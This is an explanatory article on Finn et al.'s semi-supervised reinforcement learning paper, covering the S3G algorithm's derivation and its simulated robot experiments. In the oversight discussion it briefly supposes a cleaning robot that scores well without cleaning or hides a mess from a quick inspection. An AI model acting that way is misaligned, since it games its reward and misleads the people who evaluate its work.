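# Finn et al. (2017), "Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning"

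## What problem does semi-supervised reinforcement learning pose?

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is the problem of training an agent that can observe its reward only some of the time, or only in some settings, but has to perform well in all of them. The name is an analogy to semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems whose work takes a long time to check. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017) formally defined the problem and introduced an algorithm for it, semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G). Their concern was more practical. They wanted a robot to keep learning after it leaves the laboratory, when nothing measures whether it is succeeding.

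### Where rewards come from

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. For a robot arm learning to open a door, the state is the position and speed of the arm and the door, the actions are motor commands, and the reward might be the angle to which the door has swung. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a formal model of such a task, made up of the states, the actions, the rules by which actions change states, and the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, here a neural network, for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

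A simulator already contains the angle of a door, but in the real world somebody has to supply it. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to add sensors. One group measured the door and its handle with an inertial sensor, and another used motion capture to measure how fast a four-legged robot was walking. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, also mention thermal cameras for tracking fluids. They point out that every new task needs its own instruments, so a robot that depends on them cannot learn in places where nobody has installed them. A person could label the outcomes instead, but a typical training run passes through tens or even hundreds of thousands of states. Lee and Wagenmaker (2026), in *RoboReward*, still describe real-world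 robot rewards as coming from laborious human labeling or brittle handwritten objectives, and the reward model they trained narrows the gap to human-provided rewards without closing it.

Finn and colleagues raise the objection that animals learn without a laboratory, so perhaps an agent's reward could encode something like survival or the absence of pain, which can always be measured. They answer that most reinforcement learning methods cannot learn from rewards so sparse and so remote from individual actions, and that most of the field's successes came in domains with detailed feedback built in, such as the score of a video game.

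Inverse reinforcement learning also matters for what Finn and colleagues did. It starts from behavior assumed to be good, usually demonstrations by a human expert, and infers a reward function that would explain it. The inference is ambiguous because, as Murphy notes, infinitely many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which policy is best. The demonstrations also take effort from the person giving them, who often has to move the robot's arm by hand or by remote control.

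Reward shaping means changing a reward so that it gives more guidance on the way to the goal. If the door robot is rewarded only when the door is open, it may flail for a very long time before it earns anything, and a small bonus for bringing the gripper near the handle would help. Such bonuses can backfire. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent with an added reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that don't have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that scores states and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Bonuses of this form are safe because they cancel out along a trajectory up to a constant, so going back and forth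 earns nothing extra.

### Reward on a fraction of episodes

Amodei and colleagues approached the problem as one of scalable oversight, which means supervising a system well when careful evaluation is impractical to apply to everything it does. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers might care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training episode. Training therefore relies on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals track the real objective imperfectly, which makes other problems worse. A thorough inspection might show that the robot broke something or found a way to score well without cleaning, but a glance might not.

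"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a setting in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on the reward from all of them. Much of that discussion draws on an earlier informal essay by one of the paper's authors. In the random variant, the visible rewards are a random subset. In the active variant, which Amodei et al. consider the most interesting, the agent can request the reward wherever it would most help learning, and should keep both its requests and its total training time low.

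An easy baseline is to throw away the unlabeled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but the algorithm will then generally learn very slowly. The challenge is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label. Much of the challenge is finding proxies, meaning easy-to-make observations that predict the real reward, and learning when they are reliable. The cleaning robot might discover that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the outcome of a detailed evaluation quite well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and nearly as good.

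Amodei and colleagues list four ways to use unlabeled episodes. The agent could fit a model that predicts reward from the state and use it to score the unlabeled episodes, giving these estimates less weight than observed rewards. Finn and colleagues later used a form of this as a baseline for their own method. The agent could also improve the reward model with standard techniques from semi-supervised or active learning, for example by learning to identify salient events and asking about them. The other two suggestions don't require estimating the missing reward, because the agent can learn how the world responds to actions even from an unlabeled episode. It can use those transitions to correct its predictions of how much reward will follow each state, or to improve an explicit model of the environment for planning.

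Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) formalized the active variant in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a 2016 workshop. Their agent maximizes its total reward, including rewards it never observes, minus a fixed penalty $c$ for each reward it does observe. This makes even the simplest case harder. In a repeated choice among a few options with unknown payoffs, the worst-case loss over $n$ rounds grows as $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ when observing rewards carries no penalty. The best plan in that case is to query for a while and then stop permanently, because information becomes less useful as fewer rounds remain. In longer tasks, some queries are never useful. Every chess game passes through the opening position, so knowing its reward could not change any decision. Krueger and colleagues allow queries only about the current state and action, whereas Amodei and colleagues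 imagined a less restricted agent that could ask, for example, how many points it had earned on the frame where an enemy ship blew up.

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can help with oversight because a small number of careful evaluations goes further if the agent can extrapolate from them. Amodei and colleagues also make a more speculative argument about incentives. If the sparse true reward is reliable, the agent gains from having good proxies for it, and so gains from being transparent. Hiding a mess would please the user for the moment, but the user's reaction would no longer predict the eventual evaluation, so they expect the agent to avoid it. This argument depends heavily on the true reward being reliable and on the evaluations continuing to arrive.

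*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a more exact reason to expect some benefit. It interprets one version of the proposal as an agent that occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of a situation, not necessarily the one it is in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so if a faulty sensor reports a high reward in that state, the agent never gets contrary evidence. An agent that can also learn about the state from elsewhere can cross-check. If at most $q$ states give corrupted readings, the agent can recover a state's true reward by majority vote when it can observe that reward from more than $2q$ states, or from a single state it knows to be safe. The proof covers faulty sensors but does not extend naturally to a supervisor who consistently misjudges, which is arguably the harder case for oversight.

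Amodei and colleagues proposed a series of experiments, starting with cartpole, a simple standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The experimenter reveals the reward on a random 10% of episodes and tests whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would with the reward on every episode. They thought success quite likely because the reward is so simple. Atari games would come next, where an agent should be able to learn from a few direct reward signals by reading the score on the screen. The designer can make this harder, for instance by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one, or by making it pause the game to see the score. After that would come tasks with much more complex rewards, preferably in the real world, such as robot locomotion. If learning was efficient enough, a human could provide those rewards directly.

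### Reward in a few settings

Finn and colleagues cite this proposal as a "compelling research direction", but the problem they define has a different shape. They begin with a distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$ over MDPs. Each MDP drawn from it has states, actions, dynamics that the agent generally does not know, and a reward function $R$, and they assume that $R$ is the same throughout. Episodes have a fixed length $H$, and later rewards count as much as early ones. From the distribution come two sets, $L$ and $U$. The agent can gather experience in both, but can evaluate the reward only in the labeled MDPs, those in $L$. It has to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes expected reward over the whole distribution, which is the quantity

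$$J(\pi) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\;\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\tau\sim(\pi,\mathcal{M})}\big[R(s_0,a_0) + R(s_1,a_1) + \dots + R(s_H,a_H)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory that starts with state $s_0$ and action $a_0$ and continues to step $H$. The inner average is over the trajectories that the policy produces in one MDP, and the outer average is over the MDPs.

Finn et al. illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. The labeled MDPs are a range of closed courses, and the unlabeled ones are highways and city streets. The aim is a policy that can drive on all the roads the car might meet. Murphy gives a similar example of a video game that generates a new level for every episode, and distinguishes generalizing to unfamiliar states within a known level from generalizing to unfamiliar levels. The same distinction applies here, though it depends partly on how the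 problem is formulated. Finn et al. note that their problem could equally be described as a single large MDP with very diverse starting states, but they prefer a distribution of MDPs because it keeps the analogy with semi-supervised learning.

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning differs in one important respect from ordinary semi-supervised learning, where labeled examples are scarce. The agent can practice in the labeled MDPs for as long as it likes and see every reward, but it has only a few such MDPs. A car, for example, might have unlimited practice on only three closed courses. The standard approach is to train in the labeled MDPs and hope the policy generalizes. Transfer learning, as Finn and colleagues present it, would fine-tune the policy in the new settings, but it requires a known reward function, which $U$ lacks.

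### How the two versions differ

Amodei and colleagues limit how many evaluations the agent receives, while Finn and colleagues limit where it can be evaluated. This changes the purpose of the unlabeled experience. Under the random 10% rule, the labels are spread across the whole task, so an agent that ignores the other 90% learns slowly but should eventually succeed. In Finn and colleagues' setup, an agent that ignores $U$ may never succeed, however long it trains, because it never encounters the conditions that matter.

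In the 2016 proposal, labels are also chosen differently, either at random or by the agent. In the 2017 definition, they depend on circumstances, such as where the sensors are or where a teacher is standing, and the agent cannot request more. Two of the 2017 paper's authors, Finn and Levine, later worked with Singh and colleagues on a robot that can request labels. It periodically shows its user an image and asks for a yes or no on whether the task is complete, and it learned to drape cloth and shelve books from 25 to 75 such questions per run.

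*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent can be limited when it cannot query for rewards. The paper studies tasks in which the reward always exists but a "monitor" determines whether the agent sees it. For example, when a human supervisor goes home, the agent stops receiving rewards, but the task stays the same. If even one reward can never be observed, the paper calls the problem unsolvable, since no algorithm can guarantee finding the best policy. In its example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never observe the third path's outcome. The most it can do is assume that the third path leads to a snake and choose the gold.

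By that standard, the problem in Finn et al. would look hopeless without further assumptions, because every reward in $U$ is hidden. The paper assumes that $L$ and $U$ share a single reward function, and hopes that a neural network can generalize what it learned about that function from $L$ to $U$. A shared $R$ guarantees that a state has the same reward wherever it occurs, but it does not determine the reward of states that never occur in $L$. Unlike a cleaning robot under the 2016 scheme, whose proxies would eventually be checked against a real evaluation, the agent gets no feedback in $U$ that could expose a mistaken guess.

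More recent work also uses the term in a sense closer to the random variant. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a small dataset with rewards and a large one without, both from the same MDP. It also labels them $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{U}$, but uses the letters for sets of recorded steps rather than settings.

### One distribution, or a laboratory and a world?

Finn and colleagues assume that $L$ and $U$ come from the same distribution, and say they are not concerned with large, systematic differences between the two. Yet their motivating example, which they return to at the end, is a robot that learns a skill in the lab and then explores the real world. They also warn that a reward model fitted in $L$ may fail in $U$ because the agent may meet different states there.

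These statements can be partly reconciled. A few settings drawn at random will miss much of the distribution they came from, so $L$ and $U$ can differ by chance alone. But a laboratory is not a random draw from the places where a robot might work. People can measure the reward there because they built the room for it, and they probably also cleared the floor and controlled the lighting. Similarly, closed courses differ from city streets in ways that adding more closed courses would not remove. On this reading, the gap between $L$ and $U$ is systematic, and the definition does not cover that case.

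Finn and colleagues rely on their experiments to test how much the labeled and unlabeled MDPs can differ before the approach fails. In those experiments, the unlabeled MDPs generally cover a wider range of conditions than the labeled ones, so the setup is closer to the laboratory example than to two samples from one distribution.

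## How does S3G infer a reward it cannot observe?

S3G infers the missing reward with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses the agent's own trajectories from the labeled MDPs instead of a human expert's demonstrations. The inferred reward function is a neural network, so the agent can evaluate it anywhere, including in the unlabeled MDPs, and use it to train a new policy.

The algorithm of Finn and colleagues has these steps:

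1. Train a policy $\pi_{RL}$ on the true reward $R$ in the labeled MDPs, $L$.
2. Run $\pi_{RL}$ in $L$ and save the trajectories. These are the demonstrations.
3. Start a pool of samples with the demonstrations.
4. Run a second policy, $\pi_\theta$, in the unlabeled MDPs, $U$, and add its trajectories to the pool.
5. Update a reward network, $\tilde R_\phi$, so that it favors the demonstrations over the rest of the pool.
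6. Update $\pi_\theta$ to earn more of the inferred reward.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a set number of rounds, then return $\pi_\theta$.

$\theta$ and $\phi$ are the adjustable weights of the two networks. The loop in steps 4 to 6 is almost unchanged from *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method for robots. That method uses costs, which are negative rewards.

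### The first policy

The first policy does not maximize reward alone. Its objective also includes entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big] + \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

$R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's actions, summed over the steps. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, this objective favors a policy that uses both routes, whereas a policy trained on reward alone could always take the same one. The scale of the rewards determines how much the entropy term matters. Multiplying every reward by a large number makes that term negligible and leaves the ordinary objective of maximizing expected reward.

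Finn and colleagues print a minus sign before the entropy term, both here and in their later policy objectives. This is almost certainly a slip, because a minus sign would penalize randomness, while their text describes the objective as encouraging random actions among options of roughly equal value. *Guided Cost Learning* correctly minimizes expected cost minus entropy, which is equivalent to maximizing expected reward plus entropy when cost is negative reward.

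### The maximum entropy model

The sign matters because the reward update relies on a specific assumption about the demonstrations, which is that $\pi_{RL}$ produces each trajectory with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau))$$

$Z$, the partition function, is the sum of $\exp(R(\tau))$ over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Many distributions over trajectories can match the demonstrated behavior on average, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

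$Z$ cancels in the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their total rewards. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely. A trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose reward is higher by 5 is about 150 times as likely. Low-reward trajectories are unlikely but possible, so a single clumsy demonstration does not rule out an otherwise good reward function.

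Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows why adding entropy to the objective leads to this distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they match. If $q$ is the distribution of trajectories that a policy produces, then

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(\tau) - \log p(\tau)\big] = -\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[R(\tau)\big] + \mathcal{H}(q)\Big) + \log Z$$

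$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy is also the closest to the exponential model. This would not hold if entropy were subtracted instead of added. *Guided Cost Learning* tests the entropy term in a small experiment with a simulated point mass whose true trajectory distribution was known. Without the term, the learned trajectories had roughly the right average but no variation.

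The formula holds exactly only if the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a safe route that always reaches a goal with reward 1 and a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −100. Extending the formula to this case by multiplying in the probability of each outcome treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a small penalty of $\log 2$. If the penalty for delay is large enough, the model can then assign the shortcut a higher probability than the safe route, even though the shortcut's expected reward is far lower. S3G uses the original formula, so its derivation suits predictable settings, such as a robot arm, better than unpredictable ones, such as city traffic.

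Finn and colleagues also value the randomness because varied demonstrations should lead to a reward that transfers better to $U$. If every demonstration passes an obstacle on the left, a reward for being on the left might explain them as well as a reward for reaching the goal. Demonstrations that pass on both sides count against a reward for being on the left. How often the policy takes each route also indicates how the routes' rewards compare. If it takes one route three times as often as another, then under the model the first has a total reward higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A policy that always took the best route would not show how much worse the others were.

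### Updating the reward

Step 5 adjusts the reward network to make the demonstrations as probable as possible under the exponential model, with the inferred reward $\tilde R_\phi$ in place of the true one. For $N$ demonstrations, the average log-probability is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde R_\phi(\tau_i) - \log Z$$

The first term increases when the demonstrations get more reward. With this term alone, the network could improve the objective by assigning a huge reward to everything. But the objective also subtracts $\log Z$, which increases when any trajectory gets more reward, so the network can improve the objective only by giving the demonstrations more reward relative to other trajectories.

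Computing $Z$ is difficult. Ziebart and colleagues, who studied taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh, had a map with over 300,000 road segments and could total up the possible routes efficiently by working backward from the destination. S3G can't do this because a robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, and S3G starts without a model of the arm's dynamics.

Guided cost learning instead uses importance sampling, which estimates a quantity defined over one distribution using samples from another. Suppose a policy produces each trajectory with a known probability $q(\tau)$. After $M$ trajectories, the estimate is

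$$Z = \int \exp\big(\tilde R_\phi(\tau)\big)\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(\tilde R_\phi(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(\tilde R_\phi(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Dividing by $q$ keeps trajectories that the policy produces often from counting too heavily. Computing the weights doesn't require a model of the dynamics, because the probabilities of moving from one state to the next don't depend on the learned reward and cancel out of the ratios (Finn, Christiano et al., 2016, *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*).

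Writing $w_j = \exp(\tilde R_\phi(\tau_j))/q(\tau_j)$ for the weight of sample $j$, the gradient that updates the network is

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\phi\tilde R_\phi(\tau_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\nabla_\phi\tilde R_\phi(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The first part raises the reward of the demonstrations, and the second lowers the reward of the samples, especially those to which the network assigns a high reward relative to how often the policy produces them.

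These formulas use averages, as in guided cost learning, where the S3G paper uses plain sums. Leaving out $1/M$ only adds a constant to the objective, but leaving out $1/N$ gives the demonstration term $N$ times too much weight relative to $\log Z$.

An invented example shows how the update works. Suppose each trajectory has one feature $f$, such as how close the arm ends up to its target on a scale from 0 to 1, and the inferred reward is $\phi f$. The demonstrations average $f = 0.9$. The pool contains three samples with $f = 0.9$, $0.2$ and $0.1$, all equally likely under the policy, so $q$ cancels. The gradient is 0.9 minus the weighted average of $f$ over the samples.

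At $\phi = 0$, the samples have equal weights and average 0.4. The gradient is 0.5, so $\phi$ increases. At $\phi = 2$, the weights are $\exp(1.8)$, $\exp(0.4)$ and $\exp(0.2)$, or about 6.0, 1.5 and 1.2. The good sample has most of the weight, so the weighted average rises to 0.67 and the gradient falls to about 0.23. By $\phi = 5$ the gradient is about 0.03, because the inferred reward already explains most of the difference between the demonstrations and the poor samples. With plain sums and ten demonstrations, the first part would be 9 instead of 0.9, and the gradient would stay above 8 however large $\phi$ became.

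### Why the policy supplies the samples

Samples from any policy that can produce every trajectory would eventually give the right value of $Z$, but a poor choice of policy could require far too many of them. Most of $Z$ comes from trajectories with high reward, and an arm that moves at random almost never produces one. An estimate based on random movement would usually be too low, and would jump whenever a high-reward trajectory appeared.

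The ideal $q$ is proportional to $\exp(\tilde R_\phi(\tau))$. Every sample then has the same weight, and a single sample is enough to determine $Z$. This is also the distribution that a policy approaches when it maximizes the inferred reward plus entropy, which is the objective in step 6:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\mathcal{M}\in U}\big[\tilde R_\phi(\tau)\big] + \mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

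The same policy can therefore learn the task in $U$ and supply useful samples for the next reward update. It does not have to be fully trained between updates because the importance weights correct for the mismatch.

The toy example shows why that correction is necessary. Suppose the policy improves until it produces the $f = 0.9$ trajectory in eight attempts out of ten and each of the others once. Dividing by $q$ still gives a gradient of 0.23 at $\phi = 2$. Without the division, the gradient would drop to about 0.04, and the reward would almost stop changing only because the policy had changed.

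In the early rounds, $\pi_\theta$ may not produce any good trajectories, so the pool also includes the demonstrations. If the toy pool contained only the samples with $f = 0.2$ and $0.1$, their weighted average could never exceed 0.2, so the gradient would never fall below 0.7 and $\phi$ would grow forever. *Guided Cost Learning* reports that this kind of runaway growth was frequent when the algorithm trained on small batches without adding the demonstrations to the samples.

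Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one generates samples and the other learns to distinguish them from real data. In S3G, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real data. Telling the two apart gets harder as training goes on. At first, the reward network may only need to distinguish an arm that reaches toward the target from one that flails, but later it has to detect finer differences. Finn and colleagues describe this as a form of shaping or curriculum.

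### Updating the policy

Step 6 could use any reinforcement learning algorithm. Finn and colleagues chose mirror descent guided policy search because it needs relatively few trials. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (Montgomery and Levine, 2016) introduced this algorithm, which divides the problem into two phases.

In the first phase, the algorithm trains a local controller for each of several starting positions. The controller has a separate linear rule for each time step, which turns the current state into an action and adds some noise. To improve these rules, the algorithm runs some trials, fits a linear approximation of the dynamics to them, and calculates better rules under that approximation. The approximation is accurate only near the behavior in the trials, so the new controller has to stay within a set KL divergence of the overall policy $\pi_\theta$, which is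 a single neural network. In the second phase, supervised learning trains this network to match the actions of all the local controllers, and then the next round begins.

Keeping the controllers close to the network also discourages behaviors that no single network could reproduce. *Guided Cost Learning* notes that, when the reward is changing, small steps also keep the policy from overfitting to poor early estimates of it.

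Montgomery and Levine cite an earlier guided policy search method that trained a vision-based policy with nearly 100,000 parameters in under 200 episodes. Direct methods might need orders of magnitude more episodes. However, the version of guided policy search that Montgomery and Levine describe requires the robot to start repeatedly from the same positions. This is easy in a simulator or a laboratory, but harder for a robot exploring the world, as Finn and colleagues imagine.

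### The agent as its own demonstrator

In the real-robot experiments in *Guided Cost Learning*, people gave between 25 and 30 demonstrations per task. S3G gets its demonstrations from $\pi_{RL}$ instead, which also makes the importance weights easier to calculate. The probability that a person would produce a given trajectory is unknown, so guided cost learning had to estimate it by fitting a simple bell-shaped distribution to the demonstrations. S3G can calculate a trajectory's probability directly from $\pi_{RL}$.

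Guided cost learning trains its policy on a new instance of the demonstrated task, such as pouring into a cup in a new position. In S3G, the demonstrations come from $L$ and the new samples from $U$, where the dynamics may also differ. Gleave and Toyer's derivation shows that $Z$ depends on the starting state and on which trajectories are feasible, so each MDP should strictly have its own $Z$, but S3G uses a single one for the whole pool. Some of the contrast between demonstrations and samples may therefore come from differences between the settings instead of the quality of the behavior, and the objective does not separate these two sources.

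S3G returns the policy rather than the reward function, and the robot experiments support this choice. In one task, a robot poured almonds from one cup into another whose position varied. The policy trained alongside the reward scored 84.7%, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward scored only 34%. On an easier task, placing a dish in a rack, both succeeded every time. The researchers concluded that on complex tasks the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally. A policy trained alongside it can still succeed because the reward keeps adjusting to the situations the policy encounters.

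S3G makes no direct use of the reward labels after training the first policy. Step 5 uses the demonstrations without their scores, so the true reward affects the result only through what $\pi_{RL}$ learned to do. The reward regression baseline, by contrast, fits its reward model directly to the labels. S3G also treats $\pi_{RL}$'s behavior as near-optimal, and Finn and colleagues expect the final policy to match the performance in the demonstrations. If $\pi_{RL}$ consistently stops 10 cm short of the target, the inferred reward will tend to favor stopping there too, even though the labels in $L$ would reveal the mistake.

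## What did the experiments find?

On all four simulated tasks, S3G produced a policy that succeeded more often than the one trained only in the labeled MDPs. On two of them, it also did better than the oracle, a comparison policy trained with the true reward in the settings where S3G had none. Judging by the numbers of training attempts, the inferred reward may not be the only reason for this surprising result.

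### Four simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues designed their own tasks because the standard ones could not measure generalization. Atari games and OpenAI Gym, a popular collection of reinforcement learning tasks, tested agents under the same conditions they trained in. The new tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, and the policy controls the force or torque at each joint. The simulator could calculate the reward everywhere, but the experimenters withheld it in $U$.

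In the simplest task, a point must move around an obstacle to reach a goal on a plane. The obstacle's height is 0.2 in the labeled MDP and 0.5 in the unlabeled one. The policy observes the point's position and velocity but not the obstacle's height, so it can't plan a different route for each MDP.

The second task uses a two-link reacher, an arm with two segments whose tip has to reach a specified position. The arm's mass varies from $7\times10^{-9}$ to $7\times10^{1}$ in $L$ and from $7\times10^{-9}$ to $7\times10^{3}$ in $U$, so the heaviest arm in $U$ is 100 times as heavy as the heaviest in $L$. The policy observes the joint angles, the pose of the tip, and how fast they are changing, but not the arm's mass.

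The third task has the same arm and objective, but the target's position varies across MDPs, over a wider area in $U$ than in $L$. The policy and the reward network must both locate the target in a 64 × 80 color image of the scene taken at the first time step, because neither receives its coordinates.

In the last task, a half-cheetah (a simulated running robot with six degrees of freedom) has to jump over a wall. The wall is 0.2 meters high in the labeled MDP and 0.5 meters high in the unlabeled one, and gravity is 10% of normal. The policy observes 20 numbers describing the robot's joint angles, pose and velocities, but again not the height of the wall.

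On the first three tasks, an attempt succeeds if it ends within 5 cm of the goal. The half-cheetah succeeds if it clears the wall completely. Finn and colleagues tested every policy on a wide range of settings, including $L$, $U$ and others. The success rates below are therefore averages over easy and hard settings, not scores in $U$ alone.

### Success rates

The experiments compared S3G with three alternatives. The RL policy is $\pi_{RL}$ without further training. The reward regression baseline trains a policy in $U$ using a reward model fitted in $L$. It uses the same reward network architecture as S3G, so any difference between the two comes from how they learn the reward. The oracle can use the true reward everywhere.

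| Task | RL policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-link reacher | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Reacher with vision | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Half-cheetah | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

S3G improved on the RL policy by 14 percentage points on the obstacle task and by 23 on each of the others. On the vision and half-cheetah tasks, where the oracle did best, S3G closed about three quarters of the gap between the RL policy and the oracle. This main result supports the idea that an agent can get better at a task by practicing in settings where it gets no feedback on its performance.

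The regression results show that practicing in $U$ can also hurt performance. On the obstacle task, the policy trained with the regression model succeeded less than half as often as $\pi_{RL}$, which had never practiced in $U$. On the reacher task, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 75% for $\pi_{RL}$. This is probably because the regression model learns only from $L$. If it overestimates the reward for an unfamiliar state in $U$, the policy will tend to seek out that state, and nothing corrects the error. S3G can correct such errors because it updates its reward using samples from $U$.

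The difference between S3G and regression was much smaller on the half-cheetah, at 79% against 73%, and Finn and colleagues claim an advantage only on the other three tasks. For the half-cheetah alone, they mention starting the regression, S3G and oracle policies from $\pi_{RL}$, which could already jump the lower wall. This might have helped the regression policy avoid the errors that made it fail on the other tasks, since it began close to behavior for which the reward model had been trained on real labels.

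Only the vision task requires the reward itself to adapt to each setting. On the other tasks, a reward network could learn that the goal is in a particular place, or that the robot should end up beyond the wall. On the vision task, the target's position changes between settings, so the network has to locate the target in the image and judge the arm's position relative to it, including for targets outside the area covered in $L$. S3G's 92% on this task is therefore perhaps the most informative of its four scores.

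The visual part of the network helped with this. It has three convolutional layers, which detect patterns anywhere in an image, followed by a step that outputs the image coordinates where each of 15 pattern detectors responds. Moving the target therefore mostly changes these coordinates, and extrapolating to new coordinates is easier than extrapolating to new patterns of pixels. Finn and colleagues initialized the visual layers with the weights that $\pi_{RL}$ had learned in $L$. S3G performed similarly whether these layers were frozen or all the layers were adjustable. The researchers concluded that the original visual features were already good enough. So the unlabeled practice improved how the network used the target's position, but it probably added little to its ability to find the target.

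Only one of the four tasks uses images, although the paper's abstract describes challenging tasks that require control directly from images. In that task, the network receives a single image from the start of the attempt, so the policy does not have to use visual feedback to steer the arm as it moves.

### Why did S3G beat the oracle?

S3G succeeded more often than the oracle on both the obstacle task (79% against 36%) and the reacher (98% against 80%). One would expect the oracle to do at least as well, because it was trained with the true reward, while S3G had to guess it.

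Finn and colleagues explain the result by reward shaping. They think the inferred reward guides learning better than the true one. They cite Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013), who found that the true reward is not always the best one to learn from when samples, computing power or model capacity is limited.

This could happen on the obstacle task if the true reward increases as the point gets closer to the goal. A point that heads straight for the goal would then get higher rewards until it hits the obstacle. To get past, it has to move sideways for a while without getting much closer, and a taller obstacle makes the detour longer. Guided policy search improves the policy in small steps from its current behavior, so the policy could easily get stuck pushing against the obstacle. S3G's demonstrations already go around a lower obstacle, so a reward inferred from them could favor positions along the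 detour.

This reward for closeness is an assumption about the task, though a natural one. The local controllers in guided policy search require a reward that can be differentiated twice, and Finn and colleagues give distance from a target state as an example. A reward that is 1 within 5 cm of the goal and 0 elsewhere would not qualify, so the oracle probably optimized something smoother than the success rate used to judge it. A policy can get close to the goal on average and still miss the 5 cm threshold most of the time, so even a well-trained oracle would not necessarily have the highest success rate in the table.

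Shaping in this sense is also looser than the kind Ng and colleagues studied, which they proved doesn't change which policy is optimal. The inferred reward may be easier to learn from and still be wrong about some states, and we can't tell from the success rates whether it is.

The oracle also trained on fewer samples, where a sample appears to be one attempt at the task. These are the numbers for each method. For regression and S3G, the first number counts attempts in $U$ without reward, and the second counts the attempts in $L$ used to train $\pi_{RL}$.

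| Task | RL policy | Oracle | Reward regression | S3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 250 | 250 | 300 + 250 | 300 + 250 |
| Two-link reacher | 200 | 300 | 900 + 200 | 900 + 200 |
| Reacher with vision | 250 | 650 | 1,170 + 250 | 1,300 + 250 |
| Half-cheetah | 600 | 600 | 1,400 + 600 | 1,400 + 600 |

In total, S3G had 2.2 times as many attempts as the oracle on the obstacle task and 3.7 times as many on the reacher. S3G practiced three times as much in $U$ alone on the reacher, which makes that result hard to interpret, because the oracle might have matched S3G if it had been given another 600 attempts.

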